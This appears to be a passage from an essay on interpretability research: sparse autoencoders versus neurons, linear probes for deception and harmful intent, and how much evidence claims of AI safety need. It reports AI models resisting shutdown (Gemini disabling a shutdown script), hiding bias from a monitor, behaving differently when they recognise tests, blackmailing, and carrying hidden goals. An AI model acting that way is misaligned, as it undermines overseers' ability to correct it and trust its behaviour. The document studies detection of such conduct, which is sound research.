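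The signal of structure also shows only that something is there. Olah and Jermyn say that people could still argue over how to interpret the curve detectors. If the deception team found a startlingly regular pattern along its direction, it would have good reason to keep studying that direction, but the regularity wouldn't support the interpretation "this represents deception" over others.

### Searching with an assumption and asserting it

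Much of the disagreement between the first two views goes away once we distinguish using an assumption to guide a search from claiming that it is true. Suppose the deception team assumes that deception is a direction in the model's activations, trains a probe to find that direction, and then removes it. If the model's answers change much more than they do when the team removes random directions, the team has learned that this direction affects the answers. That result would stand even if most concepts turned out not to be directions, because the team used the assumption only to choose where to look, not to test what it found. A critic who demanded proof that concepts are directions before the search began would be blocking work needed to help prove it.

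Now suppose the team looks through an SAE's dictionary, finds no feature for deception, and reports that the model has no such concept. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that the model stores its concepts as directions and that the SAE finds all of them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, whose writer also trained SAEs, doubts that the method could find a particular feature named in advance, let alone every feature relevant to safety. An assumption that does no harm when a search succeeds can therefore lead to a seriously wrong conclusion when the search finds nothing.

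Potts similarly distinguishes between exploring interpretability and relying on it. In the 2025 essay, Potts wants the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way", but concedes that interpretability has no safety successes yet. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit or to particular activations. Potts writes that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risk should, for now, rely on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for the longer term.

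In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) criticises even the use of linearity for searching. Hewitt trained one steering vector that pushes a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. If a direction stood for a concept and its length for the concept's intensity, a longer vector should produce more of the same concept. Hewitt accepts that linear probes and steering work well, but argues that researchers have let linearity shape their intuitions, and therefore which experiments they think of running. This harm is hard for a critic to demonstrate, because the evidence would have to come from experiments that nobody ran.

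### The rise and decline of sparse autoencoders

The history of SAEs is a fair test of the second view, because researchers adopted the method well before they had shown that its premises were true.

Early researchers tried to understand networks one neuron, or individual unit, at a time, and found some neurons that made no sense. The most famous of these "polysemantic" neurons, in InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2020 a group that included Olah proposed superposition as the explanation and illustrated it with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. If it also occurred in real networks, the neuron was the wrong unit to study, and researchers needed a tool to separate the features mixed inside it.

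In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used an SAE to extract many readable features from a one-layer language model (*Towards Monosemanticity*). In May 2024, Anthropic trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized commercial model, to find out whether the method would work at that scale. The team found features that responded to the same concept in text and images, and across languages. It also amplified features related to the Golden Gate Bridge to produce Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model that brought the bridge into everything it wrote.

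Golden Gate Claude made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) famous, but it was weaker evidence than it looked. It showed that amplifying the features changed the model's output. It did not show that an SAE was a good way to get that effect, because nobody had compared it with simpler methods such as prompting the model to talk about the bridge. It also did not show that the model normally uses those features to process text about the bridge.

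For about ten months, many people in the field treated interpretability and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the same thing. This changed in March 2025. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority, and Anthropic turned to transcoders, related networks that learn to imitate what a component of the model does with its input, whereas an SAE only reconstructs an activation. By February 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire had retired the public demo it introduced in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to decompose models completely to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The stated reasons are mostly about urgency, because models have begun to misbehave in serious ways and do more of their thinking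 without writing it down. The change of priorities is therefore not an admission that decomposition failed.

### Whether the field listened to its critics

The second view puts the burden of proof on critics, so it works only if researchers pay attention when critics meet that burden. Potts argued in 2026 that researchers had not done so with SAEs. On this account, the field converged on the method before it had a record of success to justify this, a complaint Potts had already made publicly in August 2024. The mathematical argument could not justify it either, since different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. Potts argued that a field that weighed the evidence would have divided its effort among several methods. Negative evaluations from outside made little difference until influential people who had worked on SAEs began to say similar things. Opinion then swung too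 far the other way, which Potts compares to deciding that carpentry is useless after learning that a jigsaw is good only for cutting curves.

Potts also thinks the freedom to explore was unequally shared, because in a field without agreed benchmarks, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to defend every assumption. A benchmark at least gives an unknown group a way to show that its idea works. Potts cites linguistics as a warning of what can happen without benchmarks. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism as a "program", not a theory, in 1995, and more than 30 years later linguists joke that it still hasn't graduated to a theory.

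This reading comes from a participant who is not neutral. Potts works on causal methods that compete with SAEs and helped build AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did badly. Potts also admits to some sour grapes about the attention Anthropic's ideas receive.

However, the people who built SAEs knew about important weaknesses and discussed them in public. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that inserting a leading SAE into a model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability did not realise this, perhaps partly because almost all SAE papers reported losses on a scale that made the damage look small. In reply, the prominent SAE researcher leogao basically agreed. Neel Nanda, another prominent SAE researcher, thought the point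 seemed true and added that nobody knew how to judge an SAE's quality, though the method might still be useful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), published two months after Golden Gate Claude, asked readers to treat its preliminary results like remarks at a lab meeting.

But these exchanges also fit part of Potts's account. The critics whom SAE researchers answered mostly worked on such methods already, and even their criticism did not slow the field much in 2024. Nobody had said in advance what result would be bad enough to make researchers stop. A critic could show that an SAE lost nine-tenths of a model's effective computing power, and a supporter could agree and carry on because the method might still be useful. Letting researchers keep an assumption "until critics show harm" settles little if nobody has agreed on what counts as harm.

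### The return to single neurons

SAEs also rested on a less explicit premise, that individual neurons are mostly unreadable. If neurons were readable, there would be much less need to train a second network to replace them. Researchers had tested this premise, but less well than their confidence suggested. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the rater in Bricken and colleagues' 2023 study gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both results were evidence for the premise, but the first came from a one-layer model, and Cammarata now thinks the tools of the time were too weak to show what neurons do.

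Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, pointed out a different mistake in a comparison that should have been fairer. Earlier work had compared SAE features with the outputs of MLP blocks, not with their neurons. Most language models are transformers, which pass each activation through a series of blocks, including MLPs. An MLP block expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function to each, and compresses the result to its original length. The neurons are the numbers in the longer list. Each position in the output mixes many neurons, and nothing in the network's design encourages a single position to mean anything.

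Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with the actual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences in which the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". They measured how well a small set of neurons C could do the job of the whole model M:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb form to the wrong one. To get m(C), they left the neurons in C alone and set all the others to their average values. To get m(∅), they set every neuron to its average. If the full model's preference were 5, the fully averaged model's 1 and the circuit's 4.6, the faithfulness would be (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9. They also ran the test in reverse, averaging only the neurons in C, which should destroy the preference if C contains everything that matters.

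Circuits built from the real neurons were about 100 times smaller than those built from the compressed list. A better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons then scored almost perfectly on both tests. Subject-verb agreement is an easy task, and the sentences all followed templates, so this doesn't show that neurons would do as well for something like deception. But one of the main reasons for preferring SAE features to neurons in this kind of work had come from comparing them with the compressed list instead of the real neurons.

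In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of any group except the "state" group changed the model's top answer. Because they chose the 23 neurons by hand, the experiment shows that a circuit contains some readable neurons but gives little evidence about the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

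Cammarata's October 2026 essay goes much further, arguing that the field misread its original evidence for superposition. The car circuit from 2020 was the only such circuit the group showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. The group thought the network stored the car among the dog neurons for later layers to recover, but no later layer recovers it. As far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published a second such circuit. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars simply responded to a V shape they share.

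Olah and Jermyn's tolerance of cherry-picking is reasonable for claims that something exists, but not for general claims. One drawing by Hooke is enough to prove that cells exist, and one circuit can prove that a surprising arrangement of connections exists. But the field also concluded that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and whether that is justified depends heavily on how many other circuits people looked at and what they found.

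Cammarata sees little unexplained mixing of jobs within the neurons of modern language models. A preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B suggests that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of one idea. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata says the percentages depend on how broadly a person defines one job, and someone who can always find a link between two uses of a neuron will find very few mixtures. Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis. Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading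 models.

### Testing the new hypothesis

The new hypothesis was at least tested quickly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) names three ways in which neurons could have been a bad unit of study. They might rarely have identifiable roles, respond to inputs too varied for a short description, or have no description precise enough to predict when they fire. The team tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's main MLP components raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one that clearly dominated. Another AI model, given a written description of a neuron, could tell a passage that activates it from a random passage with 95% accuracy. That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out.

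All of this concerned a single model. Later that month, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the first of these tests on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, still far more than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues had found. But the largest Gemma 3 model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Anyone studying a large model neuron by neuron therefore has more neurons to examine, even though the model is sparser.

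Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work done for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron adds to the model's output when it fires. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the Bible. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks clearly polysemantic only if it is judged by what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has one meaning, since a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

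*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a readable unit is not automatically the best one for a monitor.

None of this rules out superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that it probably occurs in the residual stream, the running total that every block of a transformer reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs more compression and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the deception team still has the same problem despite the neuron results, because probes like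 theirs usually read the residual stream, where a direction for deception could overlap with many others.

### How an assumption outlasts its evidence

Neurons may have been harder to read in 2020 than they are now. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements and found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, where almost none had been before. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent changes to the design of MLP blocks may have made language models sparser too. If neurons have become easier to read, the old presumption was partly right when researchers adopted it and became outdated while they still relied on it.

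There had been hints that this assumption needed re-examining. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* described the correlations between Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE features and its neurons as remarkably high, and its writer was puzzled that Anthropic had said no neuron correlated strongly. Yet Arora and colleagues report that even recent research on circuits had not used the neurons as a baseline. In August 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still started from the assumption that neurons are polysemantic. The same paper acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers had earlier identified certain unused connections in a model as interference "without further evidence", and sets out to supply some. Researchers can evidently go back and test their assumptions, but the second view includes no rule for when they should.

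The second view also leaves this testing to critics, who are often badly placed to do it. Potts estimates that the computing to train one open collection of SAEs, for Google's Gemma models, would cost more than $200,000. The comparison with neurons would have been much cheaper, because a model's neurons need no further training. Anyone about to spend that much on replacing the neurons could have first checked how well they did. Arora and colleagues now ask for this comparison whenever someone proposes a new method of this kind. Their request would let researchers work from an unproven assumption but make them responsible for the cheapest test of it.

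## The view that usefulness should replace proof

The first two views differ on who has to prove what a model represents. On a third view, researchers should judge a method by whether it does a worthwhile job better than simpler methods do, and nobody has to prove that it has found the concepts the model really uses.

The main reason for replacing proof with usefulness is that nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. Without one, researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary for errors, and it is hard to say what a good reconstruction score shows. But they can test whether a detector catches harmful requests it hasn't seen before, and they can agree on the result even if they disagree about how models store concepts.

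### Why Google DeepMind's team gave up full reverse engineering

The fullest statement of this view is *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published in December 2025. The team had dropped its earlier goal of reverse-engineering networks almost completely because progress, including its own, had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) kept leaving errors in their reconstructions, and backup components in the networks made the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models had also begun to use tools and write out long chains of reasoning, both of which most existing methods handle poorly. Newer models had started to show some of the behaviour that safety researchers worry about, which gave researchers more to test their methods on.

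Under the new approach, a project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers can't study future models yet, so they choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first and turn to complicated ones only if those fail. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the prompt made clear that the shutdown came first, the model always complied, and the team had not needed to look at its activations.

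Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but the team wants them to finish with a prediction that doesn't refer to interpretability's own concepts. The team would give little weight to a report that an SAE feature affects the output and seems to represent awareness of being tested. It would give more weight to a finding that a model blackmails people more often when steered with a vector made from prompts about tests.

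One reader objected in a comment on the post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may find things that focused work would miss, and wants part of the field to keep doing it. The team argues only that too many researchers already prefer it.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

The team changed its mind partly because of an experiment in which it had expected SAEs to do well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. The team reasoned that a probe limited to a few SAE features would be less likely than an ordinary linear probe to pick up accidental patterns, so it should work better on unfamiliar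 data.

The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some test prompts only looked harmful, for instance because they asked for synonyms of words in a harmful request. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

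The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, so the reconstructions had lost information that mattered. The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the dataset. One feature separated harmful from harmless prompts by detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before comparing the methods, which also helped the linear probe and so biased the results slightly against the SAEs.

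A single task might suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. (Two of them also worked on the DeepMind experiment, so the studies are not fully independent.) They imagined a practitioner with five standard methods, including logistic regression, a common way to fit a linear probe. For each task, the practitioner chose the method that did best on validation data, then scored it on separate test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the test scores rose. Choosing on validation data avoids trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and the average score fell slightly.

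SAEs might still have helped under harder conditions, so the researchers tested them under four such conditions. For noisy labels and shifted data, where validation scores would be misleading, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
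| Unbalanced classes | One class supplied from 5% to 95% of examples | No meaningful gain |
| Noisy labels | Up to half of the training labels were flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with changes such as translated prompts or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

In one of the shifted tasks, an SAE feature described as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts and 0.64 on French ones. It did not respond to the French phrase. The description was readable and fitted the English data, but it made the feature sound broader than it was.

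Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that combine information from every token in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too. They wrote in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline, a simpler method to compare against.

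After both studies, the DeepMind team still saw some use for SAEs. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), described them as good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but worse than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

### What the claimant and the critic now have to show

On this view, the claimant has to beat the best simple method on a task that matters, while the critic only has to produce a simpler method that does as well. If neither supplies evidence, the default is to use the simpler method.

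The critic doesn't have to refute any theory of representation, and a win for the baseline wouldn't refute one, because SAEs can lose even when the theory behind them is right. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) built artificial activations by adding up known directions, so the linear representation hypothesis, on which SAEs are based, was true by design. Linear probes still detected the features better than the best SAE, with an F1 score of 0.974 against about 0.88. (F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.)

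The team with the deception direction would instead claim that its probe catches deceptive transcripts that other methods miss. The critic would then do best to ask whether another AI model could catch just as many by reading the transcripts.

Much then depends on which baseline the claimant has to beat, because almost any probe can look useful against a weak one. In one scenario in *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the probes beat a simple search for refusal phrases by 0.385 of AUROC on average. Against the best of several AI models built to judge safety, they led by only 0.018 at recognising harmful requests and trailed by 0.010 at predicting unsafe responses. In another scenario, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 for one model.

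The task can also be wrong. In an example from the same study, a user asked for a graphic description of domestic violence and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests gave 0.998, while a probe for unsafe responses gave 0.069. Both scores were correct, but the first could have badly misled someone who wanted to know how the model would behave. Even established benchmarks need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that two of six common tests could give SAEs lower scores the longer they had trained. A test based on Kantamneni and colleagues' work was the most reliable of the six, though it struggled to tell similar SAEs apart.

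### Probes that work for the wrong reason

A probe can do well on current data for a reason that will not hold on later data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. They had models answer factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in the role of someone who would give a false answer, such as a flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94.

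But every false answer followed an instruction to play a role, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed both answers after the same role-play instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438, both worse than guessing.

A further test suggested why. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets, which broke the instruction, and a wrong answer appeared in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers as more truthful, and the exception had often ranked answers backwards in other tests. The probes had apparently learned to track whether the model was following instructions, which coincided with truth in their training data. Such a probe could be a useful lie detector until someone instructed the model to lie,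 so its good scores would not have shown that its direction represents truth.

Pragmatists can reply that pragmatic methods exposed this problem and largely fixed it without a theory of how models store truth. Von Klinski and colleagues kept the linear probe and added training examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly. The new probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction. Google DeepMind's team also warns that optimising for a proxy task can defeat its purpose. For example, a detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could fail.

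This is a good reply, but it reopens part of the question that the view set aside. To design the tests, the researchers had to ask what the probes were tracking, and they could test only the possibilities they had thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes passed all three of their tests for misleading patterns almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 on the role-play answers. Something the three tests did not cover caused its errors, so a good score shows only how a probe performs under conditions like those of the test.

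For some jobs, usefulness is enough. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used the findings to put such probes into Gemini. The best probes were about as accurate as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of requests to the larger model reduced errors further. Probes trained on short prompts at first failed on long ones, and the researchers fixed this by changing how the probes combine scores across tokens. They had much less success against attackers who adapt to the defence. The researchers did not have to say what the probe's direction represents, and the deployment is the best result so far for the pragmatic approach.

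Deception probes may also need to target specific types of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, since they picked the probes after seeing the results. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception concern them and choose probes to match.

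### When there is no outcome to measure

Kramár and colleagues could score their probes because they had examples of attacks. Researchers who want to detect strategic deception often cannot say which examples count as deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a model that summarised loan applications for a second model, which made the decision. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The first model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been hiding its bias deliberately, or it may only have picked up a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. Until researchers know which, they cannot say whether a deception detector should have raised an alarm.

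The Google DeepMind team's leading example has a similar gap. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised them as tests. Researchers computed a vector from one pair of prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations to make the model less aware of being tested. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. The DeepMind team counts this as a success for simple methods, since SAEs did no better.

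But nobody knew how often the model would misbehave outside tests, so researchers had no correct figure to compare with the 8%. If the vector also contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour they measured. The DeepMind team acknowledges this possibility but doubts that it explains the result. It also reports that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to blackmail anyone. To decide which vector gives the more realistic picture, researchers need to know what each one changes in the model, so the method's usefulness here depends on a claim about what the vectors represent.

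One pragmatic answer is to create cases where the truth is known. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. The DeepMind team values this work but notes that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated search. It is unclear whether those solutions would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal on its own.

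The team also sometimes suggests waiting. It says researchers could reasonably put off studying lie detection until they have better examples of models lying in ordinary use. That may be good advice for a research group, but it's of little help to a developer that has to decide now whether a model is safe to release.

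## The view that the burden should follow the cost of error

On a fourth view, the evidence required for a claim about a model's internals depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whereas the first three views apply the same rule to every claim. A claim that a model is honest therefore needs much stronger evidence than a claim that it is deceptive. If a team wrongly says that a model is honest, a dangerous system may go into wide use, while wrongly saying that it is deceptive may delay a release unnecessarily.

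### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument for this view in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compares the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would want to be much surer about the drug. Statisticians make a similar choice when they pick a significance level. At the 5% level, they accept a false positive in one of every twenty tests where there is no effect, and the mathematics doesn't determine that 5% is the right figure.

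Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take such risks long before they reach a conclusion. One of Douglas's examples is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical, which gave rats dioxin to see whether it caused cancer. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third, in 1990, seven experts could not agree and settled the classification by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. If a pathologist counts every borderline growth as harmless, dioxin looks safer and regulators may protect the public too little. If the pathologist counts them all as cancer, regulators may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists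 would not have solved the problem, because the higher doses had also left visible damage in the liver.

The team with the deception direction faces the same choice when it labels its transcripts. Transcripts in which a model plays a deceitful character on request are borderline cases. If the team labels them honest, its probe may learn to miss real deception that resembles acting, but if it labels them deceptive, the probe will raise more false alarms. The team has to favour one kind of error before it can calculate any detection score.

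### The objection that scientists should report probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. The evidence that the batch is clean may be strong enough for a vet to give it to monkeys but not for a doctor to give it to children. Any single verdict from the laboratory would then be wrong for one of them. If the laboratory reports the probability that the batch is clean, each can decide separately.

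Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which still requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but admitted that his position had serious difficulties. It requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses, and it doesn't resemble scientific practice, since physics textbooks, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws without assigning them probabilities.

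Douglas's better answer is that by the time scientists report a probability, they have already made choices that the reader can't see or undo. A regulator who received only the final tumour figures would not know what the pathologists had done with the borderline slides. Scientists also have authority, and people act on what they say. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

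Jeffrey seems right about the last step and Douglas about the earlier ones. The deception team should report how strong its evidence is and let others decide whether it is enough for their purposes. But it should also show how the results change when it labels the borderline transcripts the other way. A company that runs a recipe chatbot and one that gives an AI agent access to its bank accounts could then apply different standards to the same findings.

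### The threshold

Jeffrey's rule for choosing between actions is to pick the one with the higher expected value. It gives an exact standard of proof for the simplest case, in which a model is either dangerous or safe and a developer can treat it as either. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm (treating a safe model as dangerous), and M the cost of a missed danger (treating a dangerous model as safe). Each cost is how much worse the outcome is than if the developer had chosen correctly.

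Expected cost of treating the model as dangerous: (1 − p)F

Expected cost of treating the model as safe: pM

Treating the model as dangerous is the better choice when (1 − p)F is less than pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger and a false alarm cost the same, the threshold for treating a model as dangerous is a 50% probability that it is, the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil case. If a false alarm costs F and a missed danger costs 99F, the threshold is F / (F + 99F), or 1%. At a probability of 2%, treating the model as dangerous has an expected cost of 0.98F, and treating it as safe has an expected cost of 1.98F. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so nobody has to estimate either one in absolute terms.

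With that ratio, a claim of danger only needs enough support to raise the probability of danger above 1%, while a claim of safety has to show that the model is at least 99% likely to be safe. But the formula is only a rule for deciding how to act. A model with a 2% chance of being dangerous is almost certainly safe, even if the right decision is to hold it back. Jeffrey quotes the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who said that acting as if a hypothesis were true is not the same as accepting it. A researcher with evidence of this strength could justifiably recommend a delay, but could not justifiably write that the model is deceptive.

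### Why the same critique weighs more against a claim of safety

Suppose a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and experts put the chance that a new model is dangerous at 3%. The deception team runs its probe and finds nothing. If the probe works, this lowers the chance of danger to 0.5%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the developer could release the model. A critic then points out that nobody has shown that models store deception as a direction. If the probe is worthless, the chance of danger is still 3%. Let q be the probability that it is worthless. The overall chance of danger is 3q + 0.5(1 − q) percent, which reaches 1% when q is 20%. The critic can therefore defeat the claim of safety by persuading people that the probe has more than a 20% chance of being worthless.

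Now take a model that experts consider safer, with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, and suppose the probe finds signs of deception. If the probe works, the chance of danger rises to 20%. The critic makes the same objection. The overall chance is then 0.5q + 20(1 − q) percent, which stays above 1% until q passes about 97%. To defeat the claim of danger, the critic would have to show that the probe is almost certainly worthless.

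The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry doesn't depend much on their exact values. When the threshold is low, doubtful evidence of danger can still justify caution, but doubtful evidence of safety can't justify a release. The formula also determines who bears the burden of proof when there is no other evidence. If the chance of danger is 3%, the developer should treat the model as dangerous, so the burden falls on whoever says it is safe. At 0.5%, it falls on whoever says the model is dangerous. But someone has to supply this starting figure, and experts may disagree about it more than they disagree about the probe.

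### Affirmative safety and safety cases

Several proposals would put this burden on AI developers. *Affirmative safety* (2024) recommends that a regulator list the main risks and set a maximum acceptable probability for each, and that developers then show that they stay below these limits. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. The first limit would follow from the formula if losing control of an AI system were 99,999 times as bad as a false alarm. Nuclear regulators already use limits of this kind, and require reactor designers to show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

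The proposal counts evidence about a model's internals alongside evidence about its behaviour and training, and describes a demanding test for the internal evidence. Developers would receive, say, 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs, although some of the models have learned to disobey whenever they detect no monitoring. Developers would have to identify those models from their internals alone. As of 2024, according to the proposal, mechanistic interpretability had not produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. Developers have since begun to cite internal evidence in their safety reports.

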